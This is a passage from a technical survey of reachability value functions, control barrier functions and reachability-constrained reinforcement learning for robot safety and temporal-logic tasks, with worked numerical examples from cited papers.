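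Such a value can still help to train a policy, because it is higher for frequent visits than for rare ones, but its sign does not reliably show whether the task is possible. For example, changing l from −1 to −0.1 outside the goal raises the value from −0.33 to about +0.27 at γ = 0.99. For small problems, Sharpless and colleagues have another method that requires a finite number of visits and then increases that number. In the circle, it gives the correct value of +1 every time.

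### Training on the whole graph

The VDPPO algorithm trains one policy network and one value network for the entire graph. Both networks receive a label identifying the current node, and each node uses the latest estimates from the nodes it depends on. At run time, the agent starts with the complete task and moves to a smaller one whenever it satisfies a goal.

Sharpless and colleagues compared VDPPO with an automaton-based method, a planner that samples many possible action sequences, PPO with the robustness score as its reward, and PPO with a memory network. They trained each learning method three times and tested from 256 starting conditions. In a simple world where an accelerating point had to avoid buildings, every method got worse as the number of goals to visit in any order increased, but VDPPO still did best. When the order was fixed, it reliably visited up to 128 goals. VDPPO also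 had clearly the highest success rate in three harder simulations, which involved herding, package delivery, and a robot arm with a cube and a drawer. These systems had 18 to 39 dimensions.

The researchers then ran two of these tasks on real robots. In the first, a small drone and a four-legged robot had to herd three other drones through a narrow gap and keep them at a target. Without being programmed to divide the work this way, the drone flew through the gap to collect the herd while the slower robot waited on the other side, then blocked the herd from spreading out. In the second task, two drones had to keep visiting changing delivery points and returning to the four-legged robot for supplies. The four-legged robot had to stay in a central area that the drones were not allowed to enter. It learned to move to the edge nearest each drone's destination, and the robots completed their deliveries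 without crashing.

Graded margins can have side effects in long tasks. An agent may reach its target and then travel far away from everything just to increase its safety margin. Sharpless and colleagues mostly used binary margins in these experiments, and in rare cases used graded margins that were nearly binary.

### A correct value that never finishes the task

Even an exact value can produce a policy that never reaches the goal. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows this with two states, 0 and 1. The agent can move to either state at every step and must eventually reach state 1. With l = −1 in state 0 and l = +1 in state 1, the undiscounted value is +1 everywhere, because state 1 is always one step away. In state 0, both actions have a value of +1, since an agent that stays can still move to state 1 later. A policy that picks the action with the highest value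 may therefore stay in state 0 forever and score −1.

Discounting removes the tie. With the discounted reach update and γ = 0.99:

- Going to state 1 gives Q = −0.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.98.
- Staying in state 0 gives Q = −0.01 + 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96.

The agent now goes immediately, but the values of the two actions differ by 2γ(1 − γ), which shrinks from 0.02 at γ = 0.99 to 0.0002 at γ = 0.9999. Raising γ makes the value more accurate, but it also lets a smaller network error reverse the choice.

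So and colleagues solve the problem without discounting. They look for the shortest deadline by which the agent can still achieve the best possible score, and choose the best action for the time remaining. In the example, the shortest deadline is one step, and with one step left, only going to state 1 succeeds. When the agent completes the first stage, it switches to the policy for the rest of the task.

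The agent can record the worst safety margin so far and, at each step, compare the score for starting the next stage now with the score for continuing. This way, it doesn't have to calculate the deadline explicitly. A simpler version of the policy stores only whether the switch has happened, but may take longer to switch. For a repeating task, the agent visits each goal in turn and then starts again, which prevents it from postponing any goal forever.

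So and colleagues prove that these policies are optimal from any history, including one in which another controller made poor choices. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and margins that take finitely many values. It covers many combinations of "until" and "always", but not formulas such as "always, either p₁ holds or the agent will eventually reach p₂ and after that p₃".

### A safety filter for the whole task

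An ordinary safety filter enforces only the avoid requirement, so it may keep a robot safe but let it reach a state from which it can no longer finish its task. To prevent this, So and colleagues extend the filter to the complete task. Let Q(history, a) be the best score the run can still achieve after action a, given what has happened so far. If Q is zero or positive for the proposed action, the filter accepts it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest Q.

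This keeps the task possible but doesn't guarantee that the agent completes it. In the two-state example, the filter would let a controller stay in state 0 forever, because state 1 is always one step away. If the agent had to reach state 1 within ten steps, the filter would let it stay nine times and then force it to move. So and colleagues prove that the filter guarantees the full task if every "until" or "eventually" has a deadline, or if the task contains neither.

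They demonstrated the filter on a grid with two agents. The pair had to collect gear, enter a worksite within 60 steps, fetch a key before passing any doors, and keep returning to a pile of wood and a saw. The agents also had to stay exactly two cells apart. One agent's own policy was to ignore this task and go for coffee or, in another run, tea. With the task filter, the pair still completed the task. With a filter that enforced only the safety rules, the agents blocked each other and failed.

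In a similar test with a real drone, the safety-only filter kept the drone safe but did not finish the task, while the task filter did. Both tests included requirements without a deadline, such as returning to the wood and the saw, so the proof does not guarantee success in either.

### Deadlines and fallback plans

Some tasks combine a goal with a fallback, such as "land by noon, or be in the holding area at noon". Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, published in August, call this a generalised reach-avoid task. If e(s) is the margin for the fallback region and T the deadline, the score is

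max{ max over t ≤ T of min{ l(s_t), min over k ≤ t of g(s_k) }, min{ e(s_T), min over k ≤ T of g(s_k) } }

The goal and the obstacles can also move over time. If the fallback adds nothing to the goal, the problem is ordinary reach-avoid with a deadline. If there is no goal and every safe state is an acceptable fallback, the problem is pure avoidance until the deadline.

As with the balloon and its two landing fields, taking the larger of the two separate values can be too pessimistic when there is an opponent. In the paper's example, a point starts at −2 on a line. Its velocity is u + d, where the controller chooses u between 0 and 1 and the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. The point succeeds if it enters the target, between −1 and 1, within four seconds or is below 1 at the end. A disturbance of −1 keeps it out of the target, and a disturbance of +1 pushes it to at least 2 by the deadline,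 so neither condition is guaranteed on its own. But the point can't get above 1 without passing through the target, so it always meets at least one of them.

Hirsch and colleagues prove that the ordinary reach-avoid equation still gives the exact value if its starting condition at the deadline becomes min{ g, max{ l, e } }. The fallback margin e can also be used to add the next stage of a longer task, even against an opponent. The engineer first computes the value of that stage, then replaces e with the larger of e and that value. For an aircraft that should land by a deadline or else keep circling safely, the next stage is pure avoidance, so e becomes the avoid value at the deadline.

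## Control barrier functions: limiting how fast the margin may shrink

The values in the previous sections summarise whole runs, so computing them takes a grid or a lot of training. A control barrier function (CBF) only requires checking how fast the margin is shrinking at the current moment. The closer the margin is to zero, the more slowly it may shrink. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, compares CBFs to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles at a target.

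### The rate limit

Control engineers call the action an input and write it as u. Most CBF methods assume that the dynamics are affine in the input, meaning that the state changes at a rate with one part independent of u and one part proportional to it:

ds/dt = f₀(s) + B(s)u

Let h be a function of the state with a continuous slope. It is a CBF if, at every state where h is zero or positive, some allowed input satisfies

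dh/dt = ∇h · f₀(s) + ∇h · B(s)u ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, usually α(h) = ch for a positive constant c. If c is 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most 2 per second when it is 4, by at most 0.5 per second when it is 1, and not at all when it is 0. With this choice of α, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−ct), the curve it would follow if it always fell at the maximum allowed rate. That curve never reaches zero, so any sufficiently smooth controller that meets the condition keeps the system in the set where h ≥ 0.

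Outside the set, −α(h) is positive, so the condition requires h to rise. Molnar and Ames point out that a controller that also meets the condition there brings the system back to the set. In their road-network simulation, a vehicle that started outside the road returned to it and stayed on it.

### Correcting a proposed input

A safety filter changes another controller's proposed input u_d as little as possible. Write p for ∇h · f₀ + α(h) and q for ∇h · B. The filter solves

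minimise ‖u − u_d‖² subject to p + q · u ≥ 0

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. With one barrier and no input limits, it has an explicit solution. If u_d meets the constraint, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted input lies where p + q · u = 0, and the shortest way there is along q. Substituting u = u_d + λq gives λ = −(p + q · u_d)/‖q‖², so in both cases

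u = u_d + max{ 0, −(p + q · u_d) } q / ‖q‖²

Suppose a robot with direct control of its velocity is at (3, 0), outside a disk of radius 2 m at the origin. Its margin is h = 1, and q = (1, 0). With c = 1 per second, p = 1. If the proposed velocity is (−2, 1), then p + q · u_d = −1, so the filter returns (−1, 1) instead. The robot approaches the disk half as fast, and its sideways motion does not change.

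The formula fails where q = 0, because the input then has no immediate effect on h. At such states, p must already be zero or positive. With unlimited inputs, this is the only condition needed to show that h is a CBF.

### The condition for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent acts in discrete steps, so the condition compares the current state with the next one:

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s), with 0 < η ≤ 1

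With η = 0.1, a margin of 4 may fall to 3.6 after one step and 3.24 after two. With η = 1, the condition only requires the next state to have a non-negative margin. A continuous rate limit c held over a step of Δt seconds corresponds to 1 − η = e^(−cΔt).

Checking this condition on recorded data requires only s and s′, not a model of the dynamics. However, h(s′) can depend nonlinearly on the action even when the dynamics are affine, so finding the nearest permitted action may no longer be a quadratic program. An agent with a short list of actions can test each one if it can predict the next state.

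The continuous formula can fail when it is checked only at discrete moments. Suppose h = 1, c is 20 per second, and the controller holds its input for 0.1 s. The formula allows h to fall at 20 per second, so h can reach −1 by the next check.

### Why the distance to the wall is not a CBF

The car that approaches a wall can brake at up to 2 m/s². Its acceleration is u, so its distance changes at −v and its speed at u. If h is the distance d, then

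dh/dt = −v

The input does not appear in the condition, so q = 0 everywhere. With c = 1 per second, the condition is v ≤ d. It holds at a distance of 8 m and a speed of 6 m/s, so the filter accepts any input, even though the car can no longer stop in time. At 5 m and the same speed, the condition fails, and no input can make it hold.

A margin's relative degree is the number of times it has to be differentiated before the input appears. The distance has relative degree 2, because its second derivative is −u. The speed-limit margin, 6 − v, has relative degree 1.

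Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees*, use a standard recipe for margins of higher degree. The engineer takes the left side of the failed condition plus α(h) and treats the result as a new margin. For the car, this gives

b = cd − v

The derivative of b = cd − v is −cv − u, which contains the input u. Under full braking (u = −2), the derivative is 2 − cv, which is non-negative at speeds up to 2/c. If the car's top speed is 6 m/s, this covers every speed as long as c is at most 1/3. Choosing c = 1/3 gives b = d/3 − v, which is a CBF despite the weak brakes.

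The avoid value, d − v²/4, also works. Its derivative is −v − (v/2)u, which is zero under full braking. For a moving car, the filter's condition becomes

u ≤ −2 + 2ch/v

At 13 m and 6 m/s, h is 4. With c = 0.5 per second, the car must brake at 1.33 m/s² or harder, while with c = 2 per second it may still accelerate at up to 0.67 m/s². As h approaches zero, both settings require full braking.

The simpler barrier needs much more room:

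| Speed (m/s) | Distance required by d − v²/4 (m) | Distance required by d/3 − v (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 18 |

### Barriers that conflict

With several barriers, a filter can impose one condition for each. Every condition may be satisfiable alone while no input satisfies them all.

Suppose a small robot stands between two sliding doors that each close at 1 m/s. It moves along the line between them at velocity u, and its margins h₁ and h₂ are the distances to the left and right doors. The two conditions are

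u − 1 ≥ −ch₁ and −1 − u ≥ −ch₂

If the robot is 0.5 m from each door and c = 1 per second, the first condition requires u ≥ 0.5 and the second requires u ≤ −0.5.

Molnar and Ames give an exact test for such conflicts. Let p_i and q_i belong to barrier i. Some input satisfies every condition if and only if, for all multipliers λ_i ≥ 0,

Σ λ_i q_i = 0 implies Σ λ_i p_i ≥ 0

Whenever a weighted sum of the conditions cancels the input, the rest of the sum must not be negative. Adding the two door conditions cancels u and leaves c(h₁ + h₂) − 2 ≥ 0, so the gap must be at least 2/c metres. Molnar and Ames assume unlimited inputs, but a limit such as u ≤ 1 is another linear inequality and can be added to the conditions with its own multiplier.

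If the doors close completely, the conflict reflects a real danger. If they stop 0.8 m apart, the robot can stay in the middle forever, and the conflict comes only from the choice of c. Raising c to 2.5 makes the conditions compatible down to a gap of 0.8 m.

*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* defines a group of barriers as valid if, at each state where all of them are non-negative, a single allowed input satisfies every barrier's condition. Any controller that always chooses such an input keeps the system in the set of states where all the barriers are non-negative.

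### What a composite barrier solves

Merging the barriers first leaves the filter with one inequality. If inputs are unlimited, that inequality has a solution wherever q is not zero, and the explicit formula applies. But the slope of a soft minimum is a weighted average of the individual slopes, which can cancel and make q zero.

For the doors that stop 0.8 m apart, with c = 2.5 per second, the separate conditions are compatible but the composite condition fails. Just before the doors stop, a robot in the middle has two margins of 0.4 m, and u = 0 satisfies both separate conditions exactly. With κ = 10, the soft minimum is 0.331 and may fall at no more than 0.83 m/s. It falls at 1 m/s whatever the robot does, because moving away from one door brings the robot closer to the other.

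Raising c to 3.1 fixes this case. If the doors stop 0.1 m apart, no α works at κ = 10, because the soft minimum midway between the doors reaches zero when the gap is 0.139 m and the doors are still closing. Yet the robot is never in danger of touching a door, and the separate conditions are compatible with c = 20. Raising κ above 14 keeps the soft minimum positive at the midpoint until the doors stop.

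Molnar and Ames prove that the soft maximum is a CBF for unlimited inputs if the separate conditions pass their test with the soft maximum's weights as multipliers. The soft maximum is never below any of its margins, so the composite condition allows at least as fast a fall as each separate condition. This argument fails for the soft minimum, which is never above any of its margins. It also fails for the soft maximum once the engineer subtracts the buffer that prevents it from accepting unsafe states. For nested combinations, Molnar and Ames say that their construction gives only a candidate CBF, which the engineer still has to check.

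Input limits make the problem worse, because q then has to be large enough as well as non-zero. If the robot is 1 cm to the right of the middle in the 0.8 m gap, with c = 2.5 and κ = 10, moving left at 0.025 m/s satisfies both separate conditions. The composite's slope is only −0.1, so its condition requires the robot to move left at 1.75 m/s. A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s can't satisfy that condition, although it is in no danger.

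### Relaxing the condition inside the set

Keeping the system in a set strictly requires the rate limit only at the edge. Rabiee and Hoagg (2024), in *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints*, therefore define a relaxed CBF, which has to meet the condition only where h = 0. Their filter can choose a slack variable μ, at a cost, and satisfies

dh/dt + α(h) + μh ≥ 0

The slack can loosen the condition when h is positive but has no effect when h is zero. This removes the false conflict in the 0.8 m gap, where the soft minimum stays positive in the middle. The method still assumes that the input affects h at every edge state where h would not rise on its own. With κ = 10, the doors that stop 0.1 m apart violate this assumption.

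### Mixing relative degrees

A soft minimum of the raw distance d and the speed margin 6 − v can make the filter require impossible braking, even though its first derivative contains the input and it therefore appears to have relative degree 1. If the car is 0.1 m from the wall at 3 m/s, then with κ = 10 nearly all the weight is on the distance, and with c = 1 the filter would require braking at about 10¹³ m/s².

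The solution is to bring every margin to the same stage before merging. For the car, the margins become d/3 − v and 6 − v, both in metres per second. Braking raises both, so their slopes can't cancel. If w₁ is the weight on the first margin, full braking changes the soft minimum at a rate of 2 − w₁v/3, which is positive at any speed below 6 m/s, so this composite is a CBF even with the brake limit.

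Rabiee and Hoagg (2023) simulated a wheeled robot among six obstacles and a surrounding wall, with its speed limited to between −1 and 9. The seven position margins had relative degree 2, and the two speed margins had relative degree 1. With κ = 10 and 1,000 control updates per second, the robot reached all four goals without violating a constraint.

The original margins are still needed alongside the raised ones. A car inside the wall, with d = −1 and v = −1, has a raised margin of d/3 − v = +0.67 because it is moving out. The guarantee therefore covers only starting states where both the original and raised margins are non-negative.

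### Limited inputs

Rabiee and Hoagg also treat input limits as safety margins. They make the real input part of the state and let the filter control how it changes. For the car, the acceleration a becomes a state variable, and its limits become the margins a + 2 and 2 − a, which are included in the soft minimum. This raises the relative degree of the distance from 2 to 3, so the engineer has to apply the recipe once more. The method still relies on the assumption about the input's effect at the edge.

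*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions* instead starts from a known backup set where the system can stay safe. At every moment, the method keeps a planned trajectory that is safe throughout and ends in the backup set. One optimisation chooses the current input, adjusts the plan and can shorten the remaining horizon. The paper proves that this optimisation always has a solution, even with input limits. The method also addresses the short-sightedness of ordinary CBF filters, which may let a robot drive towards a dead end and then correct it sharply. In 100 simulated trials with a wheeled robot in a crowded space, the method had no safety violations. It reached the goal more often and took less computing time than a predictive controller and two other CBF filters.

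### Barriers with kinks

An engineer can also keep the exact minimum. Where two margins tie, its gradient is undefined, but its rate of change in any given direction is still defined. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions* extends the CBF definition to such functions. For a minimum, the rate at a tie is the smaller of the two margins' rates, so the input must satisfy the conditions for both. These conditions can conflict, as they can with separate barriers, but only at ties. For a maximum, the rate at a tie is the larger of the two, so satisfying either condition is enough. The permitted inputs may then form two separate regions, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right, and a single quadratic program can't search both.

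Enwerem and Baras (2023), in *Safe Collective Control under Noisy Inputs and Competing Constraints*, smooth the kink with a polynomial instead of exponentials. For two margins, the minimum is

½ ( h₁ + h₂ − |h₂ − h₁| )

One method replaces the absolute value with a smooth curve when the margins differ by less than β, and leaves it exact elsewhere. In simulations, this method produced more cautious inputs than the exponential version. But the smoothed value is slightly too high when the margins are nearly equal. With the fifth-degree polynomial, the error is at most about 0.07β, so the engineer should subtract about 7 mm when β = 0.1 m.

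The published formula for more than two margins is unsafe. It returns the smaller of the first margin and the sum of the others, so margins of 3, −1 and 5 give 3 even though the second margin is violated. Combining the margins two at a time avoids this error.

### The loss of convexity

In March 2026, Arslan and Atanasov objected that combining margins often destroys convexity. A convex function never lies below any of its tangents, so a robot can use a convex margin's current value and slope to judge whether a distant goal is safe. If the tangent is non-negative at the goal, the true margin there is also non-negative.

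The distance from a point obstacle is convex, but the minimum of two such distances usually isn't. Suppose a robot is at 0.5 on a line, with obstacles of radius 1 centred at −2 and 2. Its margins are 1.5 and 0.5. For a goal at −2, the tangent of the first margin gives 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, so the robot correctly rejects the goal. The minimum of the two margins is 0.5 and increases to the left, so its tangent gives 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, and the robot would accept the same goal even though it is at the centre of an obstacle.

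The objection concerns methods that choose goals by extrapolating from the current state. A filter that checks the composite at every moment can still stop the robot before it enters the obstacle, but the robot then never reaches its goal.

Besides convexity, Arslan and Atanasov's guarantee requires the barrier's rate c to match the rate at which the robot approaches its goal. If c is twice that rate, the barrier constraint allows a robot 1 m from an obstacle to have a goal up to 1 m inside the obstacle.

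### Barriers and the avoid value

A CBF for a requirement cannot certify more states than the avoid value does. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) explains that the states where a CBF is non-negative form a control invariant set inside the allowed region, and that the avoid value gives the largest such set. Hand-made CBFs usually give a smaller one, as d/3 − v does for the car, but they are easier to construct because an engineer can write a formula like d/3 − v on paper.

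The avoid value V_A is itself a CBF if its gradient is continuous. From any safe state, the best input keeps V_A from falling, which satisfies the CBF condition for every α. However, most avoid values have creases where the gradient is undefined, so the filter has no gradient to use there.

A CBF condition restricts the input gradually. The safest policy for the avoid value, in contrast, never lets V_A fall, so it would brake fully at 13 m and 6 m/s, even with 4 m to spare. Using this policy only when V_A is close to zero leaves more freedom for the task but often produces jerky motion, as Choi and colleagues note.

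Ganai and colleagues point out that the avoid value doesn't guarantee a return to safety from outside the safe set. If a margin of −1 is unavoidable, staying at −0.5 forever afterwards doesn't change the worst margin. A CBF does force a return if its condition can be satisfied outside the set.

### The control barrier-value function

Choi and colleagues combine the two ideas in the control barrier-value function. With a rate c ≥ 0 and a look-ahead of T seconds, it is

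V_c(s) = max over policies of [ min over τ from 0 to T of e^(cτ) g(s_τ) ]

With disturbances, the policy must maximise this minimum against the worst case. Setting c = 0 gives the ordinary avoid value for the same look-ahead. A positive c gives later margins more weight, so a margin that shrinks no faster than e^(−cτ) does not lower the result. For the car at 13 m and 6 m/s, the avoid value is 4, but with c = 0.5 the new value is 13, the current distance, because under full braking the weighted distance never falls below its starting value. At 9 m, both values are zero. The weight is always positive, so it never changes the margin's sign, and both functions identify the same safe states.

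The definition also produces the CBF condition. Under the best policy, the value now is at most e^(cΔt) times the value one step later, so

V_c(s′) ≥ e^(−cΔt) V_c(s)

This is the discrete-time condition from earlier. An engineer can therefore compute a CBF with the largest possible safe set instead of guessing one. Choi and colleagues did this on grids for a car-like vehicle and for a point with controlled acceleration, so their method can handle no more state variables than other grid methods.

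### Why standard learning cannot compute it

In discrete time, without disturbances, the corresponding update is that of Akametalu and colleagues, but with a γ of at least 1:

V(s) = min{ g(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }, with γ = e^(cΔt)

Ganai and colleagues' 2024 survey describes learning a control barrier function online as an open challenge, because learning needs γ below 1 and the barrier condition needs γ of at least 1.

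For the car parked 8 m from the wall, if the initial guess is −10 everywhere and γ = 1.05, the updates give −10.5, then about −11.0, and keep moving away from the true value of 8. Some doomed states have no finite value to converge to. If the margin stays at −1 forever, the weighted minimum is −e^(cT), which falls without limit as T grows.

Fisac and colleagues' update converges, but its solution is not a CBF. Where a CBF is zero, some action must keep it from turning negative. In their solution with γ = 0.99, if the discounted value is 0 and the current margin is 5, the best next value is about −0.05, so every action makes the value negative.

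### Later answers

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, published in July 2026, starts from Choi and colleagues' function and obtains a contraction that preserves the sign, but its weight, e^(−λτ), decays with time, while theirs grows. As a result, in the version for avoidance, the value is 0 at every state from which the system can stay safe forever, as with Akametalu and colleagues' update. The value therefore can't be used to limit how fast the system approaches the edge of the safe set.

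Other researchers drop the discount. In the fixed-horizon method of Feng and colleagues, a growing weight would stay finite, reaching only about 4.5 with c = 0.5 over three seconds. They offer discounting as an option for reach-avoid tasks, where it gives a denser learning signal, but their weight also decays.

Manda and colleagues avoid the recursion by training a network directly on the differential equation for the barrier-value function:

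min{ g(s) − h(s), max over u of ∇h · (f₀(s) + B(s)u) + ch(s) } = 0

The training loss is the squared error in this equation plus a penalty wherever the CBF condition fails. Because the network never learns from its own estimates of later states, c can be positive. The method has been applied to a model of an F-16 with seven state variables. The method requires known dynamics, and a small average error at sampled states doesn't prove that the condition holds between those states.

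*Contract2Reach* (2026) divides the original equation into time steps in a way that yields a contraction, and solves a fixed-point problem at each step. Its solution converges to the undiscounted value, which corresponds to c = 0. Wherever that value is differentiable, it satisfies the CBF condition for every α, so an engineer could learn it once and choose the rate limit afterwards.

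## Training a policy under the combined constraint

An avoid value lets an engineer find the safest action in any state, but that action rarely advances the task. An agent that has to collect reward needs a task value too. The engineer can either train the task policy without a safety constraint and correct its actions at run time, or build the avoid value into the training.

### Filtering a freely trained policy

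A run-time filter needs only Q_A(s, a), the best achievable worst margin after taking action a in state s. If the task policy proposes an action whose Q_A exceeds a threshold ε, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action with the highest Q_A. If Q_A is exact, ε can be zero. Engineers call this filter least-restrictive because it leaves every action above the threshold unchanged. Unlike the quadratic-program filters used with control barrier functions, it doesn't need dynamics that are affine in the action or the gradient of the safety value.

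The abrupt switch can make a robot jitter. Suppose a robot has a top speed of 1 m/s, picks a new velocity every 0.1 s, and has a task policy that always drives toward the wall at full speed. When the robot is 5 cm away, the next step would take it 5 cm into the wall, so the filter intervenes. Stopping and backing away have the same avoid value here. If the filter picks backing away at full speed, the robot is 15 cm from the wall at the next step, and the filter allows the task policy's action again. The robot then moves back and forth between 5 and 15 cm from the wall, reversing direction ten times a second. Rao and colleagues consider such erratic interventions especially undesirable when a person shares control of the machine.

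Filtering can also reduce reward. If the task policy steers the agent toward a shortcut through a forbidden zone, the filter stops the agent at the edge. A policy trained under the constraint could have learned to go around the zone.

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, built a filter with ordinary Q-learning, using a discounted sum in place of the worst margin. Each safe step earns between 0 and 1, and more when the agent is further from failure. Entering the failure set at step t costs

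1 / ( γᵗ(1 − γ) )

With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 at the start of an episode and about 273 after 100 steps. This growth cancels the discounting, so a distant failure always outweighs the rewards before it. The exact value is therefore positive in the safe set and negative in every doomed state. But the state has to include the time, and episodes need a maximum length to keep the penalty finite.

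Sue and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the system in the safe set if the value is exact. This guarantee does not hold for a learned value, so they raise ε until the filter is cautious enough. For a simulated car that had to steer round an obstacle, a parameter search gave ε = 67.38, far above the theoretical zero. With that setting, the car had no violations in testing and earned the highest average return of the methods without violations. They also used the filter to keep a real soft robotic limb inside a specified region.

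### Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single policy for both purposes. Let V_r^π be the expected return of policy π and V_A^π its worst margin over time. Their problem, with signs converted, is to maximise the average over starting states of

- V_r^π(s), if s is in the safe set
- V_A^π(s), if s is outside it

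subject to V_A^π(s) ≥ 0 for every starting state in the safe set. A doomed agent can't satisfy the constraint, so its only objective is to make the worst violation as small as possible.

The safety value describes the policy being trained, so its learning target uses that policy's next action instead of the safest one:

y = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), Q_A^π(s′, π(s′)) }

The agent can then take risks well inside the safe set, as long as its own later actions keep the margin positive.

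The safe set is unknown when training starts. Yu and colleagues avoid having to identify it by giving each state its own Lagrange multiplier λ(s), which a neural network computes. Training looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ V_r^π(s) + λ(s) V_A^π(s) ]

Where the policy has a positive safety margin, lowering λ(s) lowers the score, so the multiplier falls towards zero and the agent pursues reward. In a state where no policy can satisfy the constraint, V_A^π stays negative and λ(s) rises without limit, until the reward has little effect on the policy. The multiplier therefore distinguishes the two kinds of state without requiring the safe set to be known in advance.

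An implementation has to cap the multiplier. Suppose an agent that cannot avoid violating the constraint can either collect a reward of 10 and reach a worst margin of −1, or collect nothing and reach −0.9. With the multiplier at a cap of 50, the scores are 10 − 50 × 1 = −40 and 0 − 50 × 0.9 = −45, so the agent chooses the worse violation. The cap must exceed 100 to reverse this choice. Yu and colleagues prove that the method matches the original problem as the cap goes to infinity.

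The algorithm updates the value networks fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Training converges to a locally optimal policy if the updates keep these relative speeds, the system is finite and deterministic, and the chosen family contains a policy that is safe throughout the relevant part of the safe set.

In one of the 2022 experiments, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted height range of 0.5 to 1.5. The constraint combined the two height limits into the margin min(z − 0.5, 1.5 − z), where z is the height. The trained policy tracked the circle closely inside the range and did not violate either limit. A version with a hand-made barrier condition also stayed safe but mostly flew horizontally.

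The method aims only for safety after training. Yu and colleagues observed more violations early in training because the agent explores the edge of the safe set. Later researchers found further weaknesses in how the method treats randomness and states from which a violation is unavoidable.

### RESPO: getting back into the safe set

An agent that minimises its worst violation can stay unsafe forever. Suppose a robot stands in shallow water with a margin of −0.2, and the only way out is five steps through deeper water with a margin of −1. Its worst margin is −0.2 if it stays and −1 if it leaves, so under the 2022 objective it stays in the water. The worst margin is also a weak learning signal, because it doesn't reflect improvements that leave the worst moment unchanged.

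In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ganai, Gong and colleagues responded with Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO). They replace the worst margin with V_c, the expected discounted sum of violation sizes, where a safe state contributes zero. With γ = 0.99, the robot's discounted violations total 20 if it stays and about 5.1 if it leaves, so it leaves. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 2 and 3.9, so it stays. Their result on re-entry therefore requires γ to be close enough to 1. Under that condition, in a deterministic system, the optimal policy returns to safety whenever any policy can, with the smallest discounted total of violations.

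RESPO also estimates p(s), the probability that even the safest policy will violate the constraint from state s. The estimate moves towards

1 if s is in the failure set, and γ p(s′) otherwise

The policy then solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ (1 − p)(V_r^π − λV_c^π) − p V_c^π ]

When p is 0, this is a constrained reward problem, and when p is 1, only the violations count. Intermediate values are used for random dynamics, where a policy can be more or less safe.

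Discounting biases p downwards. If a violation is certain in 100 steps and γ = 0.99, p is only 0.37, so the objective still gives most of its weight to the reward problem. Because V_c is never negative, the multiplier λ can only rise, and in a random environment it may keep rising until the reward has little influence.

The algorithm therefore depends on the value networks learning fastest, followed by the policy, then p, and finally the multiplier. Ganai and colleagues tested other speeds for p. When p learned too fast, it described the current policy instead of the safest one. When it learned too slowly, the multiplier grew large while p was still learning. Both changes made the agent overly cautious and reduced its reward.

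In the 2023 tests, RESPO usually earned the highest reward among the constrained methods while keeping violations low. On a button-pressing task, the 2022 method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. In another test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. Avoiding the walls took priority over staying at least 0.5 m apart, and staying within 0.8 m of each other was only a preference. RESPO's drones never touched the walls and usually respected the distance limits. This ranking was possible because the requirements were kept separate instead of being merged into a single margin, which would have hidden it.

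### RC-PPO: the cheapest safe way to a goal

An agent with a destination often needs to get there efficiently. A drone, for example, should reach its landing site without crashing and use as little energy as possible. The policy that optimizes a weighted sum of progress and energy use may not be the best policy for this problem, whatever the weights.

So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, convert the problem into pure reaching by adding two variables to the state:

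- y is −1 until the agent fails, then +1 forever.
- z is the remaining cost budget, which falls by the cost of each step.

The new target margin, with signs converted, is

l̂(s, y, z) = min{ l(s), −Cy, z }

where C is a positive constant. This is non-negative only if the agent is at the goal, has never failed and has not overspent. The lowest achievable cost is the smallest starting budget from which the agent can still reach this extended goal.

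Suppose a fast route has a cost of 8 and a slow one has a cost of 5. With a budget of 6, the fast route ends at z = −2 and the slow one at z = 1, so only the slow route succeeds. With a budget of 4, neither route succeeds. The smallest workable budget is 5, and the policy for that budget takes the slow route.

RC-PPO (Reach Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization) trains one policy for a range of budgets, drawing a random budget at the start of each training episode. It then makes the policy always take its most likely action, fine-tunes the value for this fixed policy, and finds the smallest workable budget for each state by repeatedly halving an interval. A separate network can learn these budgets in advance to save time during operation. The discounted reach value tends to be an underestimate, so the search may return a larger budget than necessary.

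So and colleagues reported that RC-PPO had up to 57% lower total costs than existing methods, with comparable success rates. It swung a pendulum back and forth to build up energy instead of forcing it straight upright, and it flew a drone downwind first to save power. They also ran a standard algorithm with a wide range of reward weights, and RC-PPO beat every resulting trade-off.

Its weaknesses come from the added variables and the assumption of deterministic dynamics. An agent that approaches the goal and then crashes can have the same value as one that gets equally close and stays safe, since neither reaches the goal. The theory also excludes domain randomisation, the common practice of varying the simulator during training to prepare a policy for real hardware.

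### Reaching the goal with a required probability

Pan and colleagues extended the problem to random dynamics in May 2026. Their agent should minimise its expected cost while reaching the goal safely with at least a chosen probability p. They learn the value

V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ l(s), γ E[V(s′)] } }

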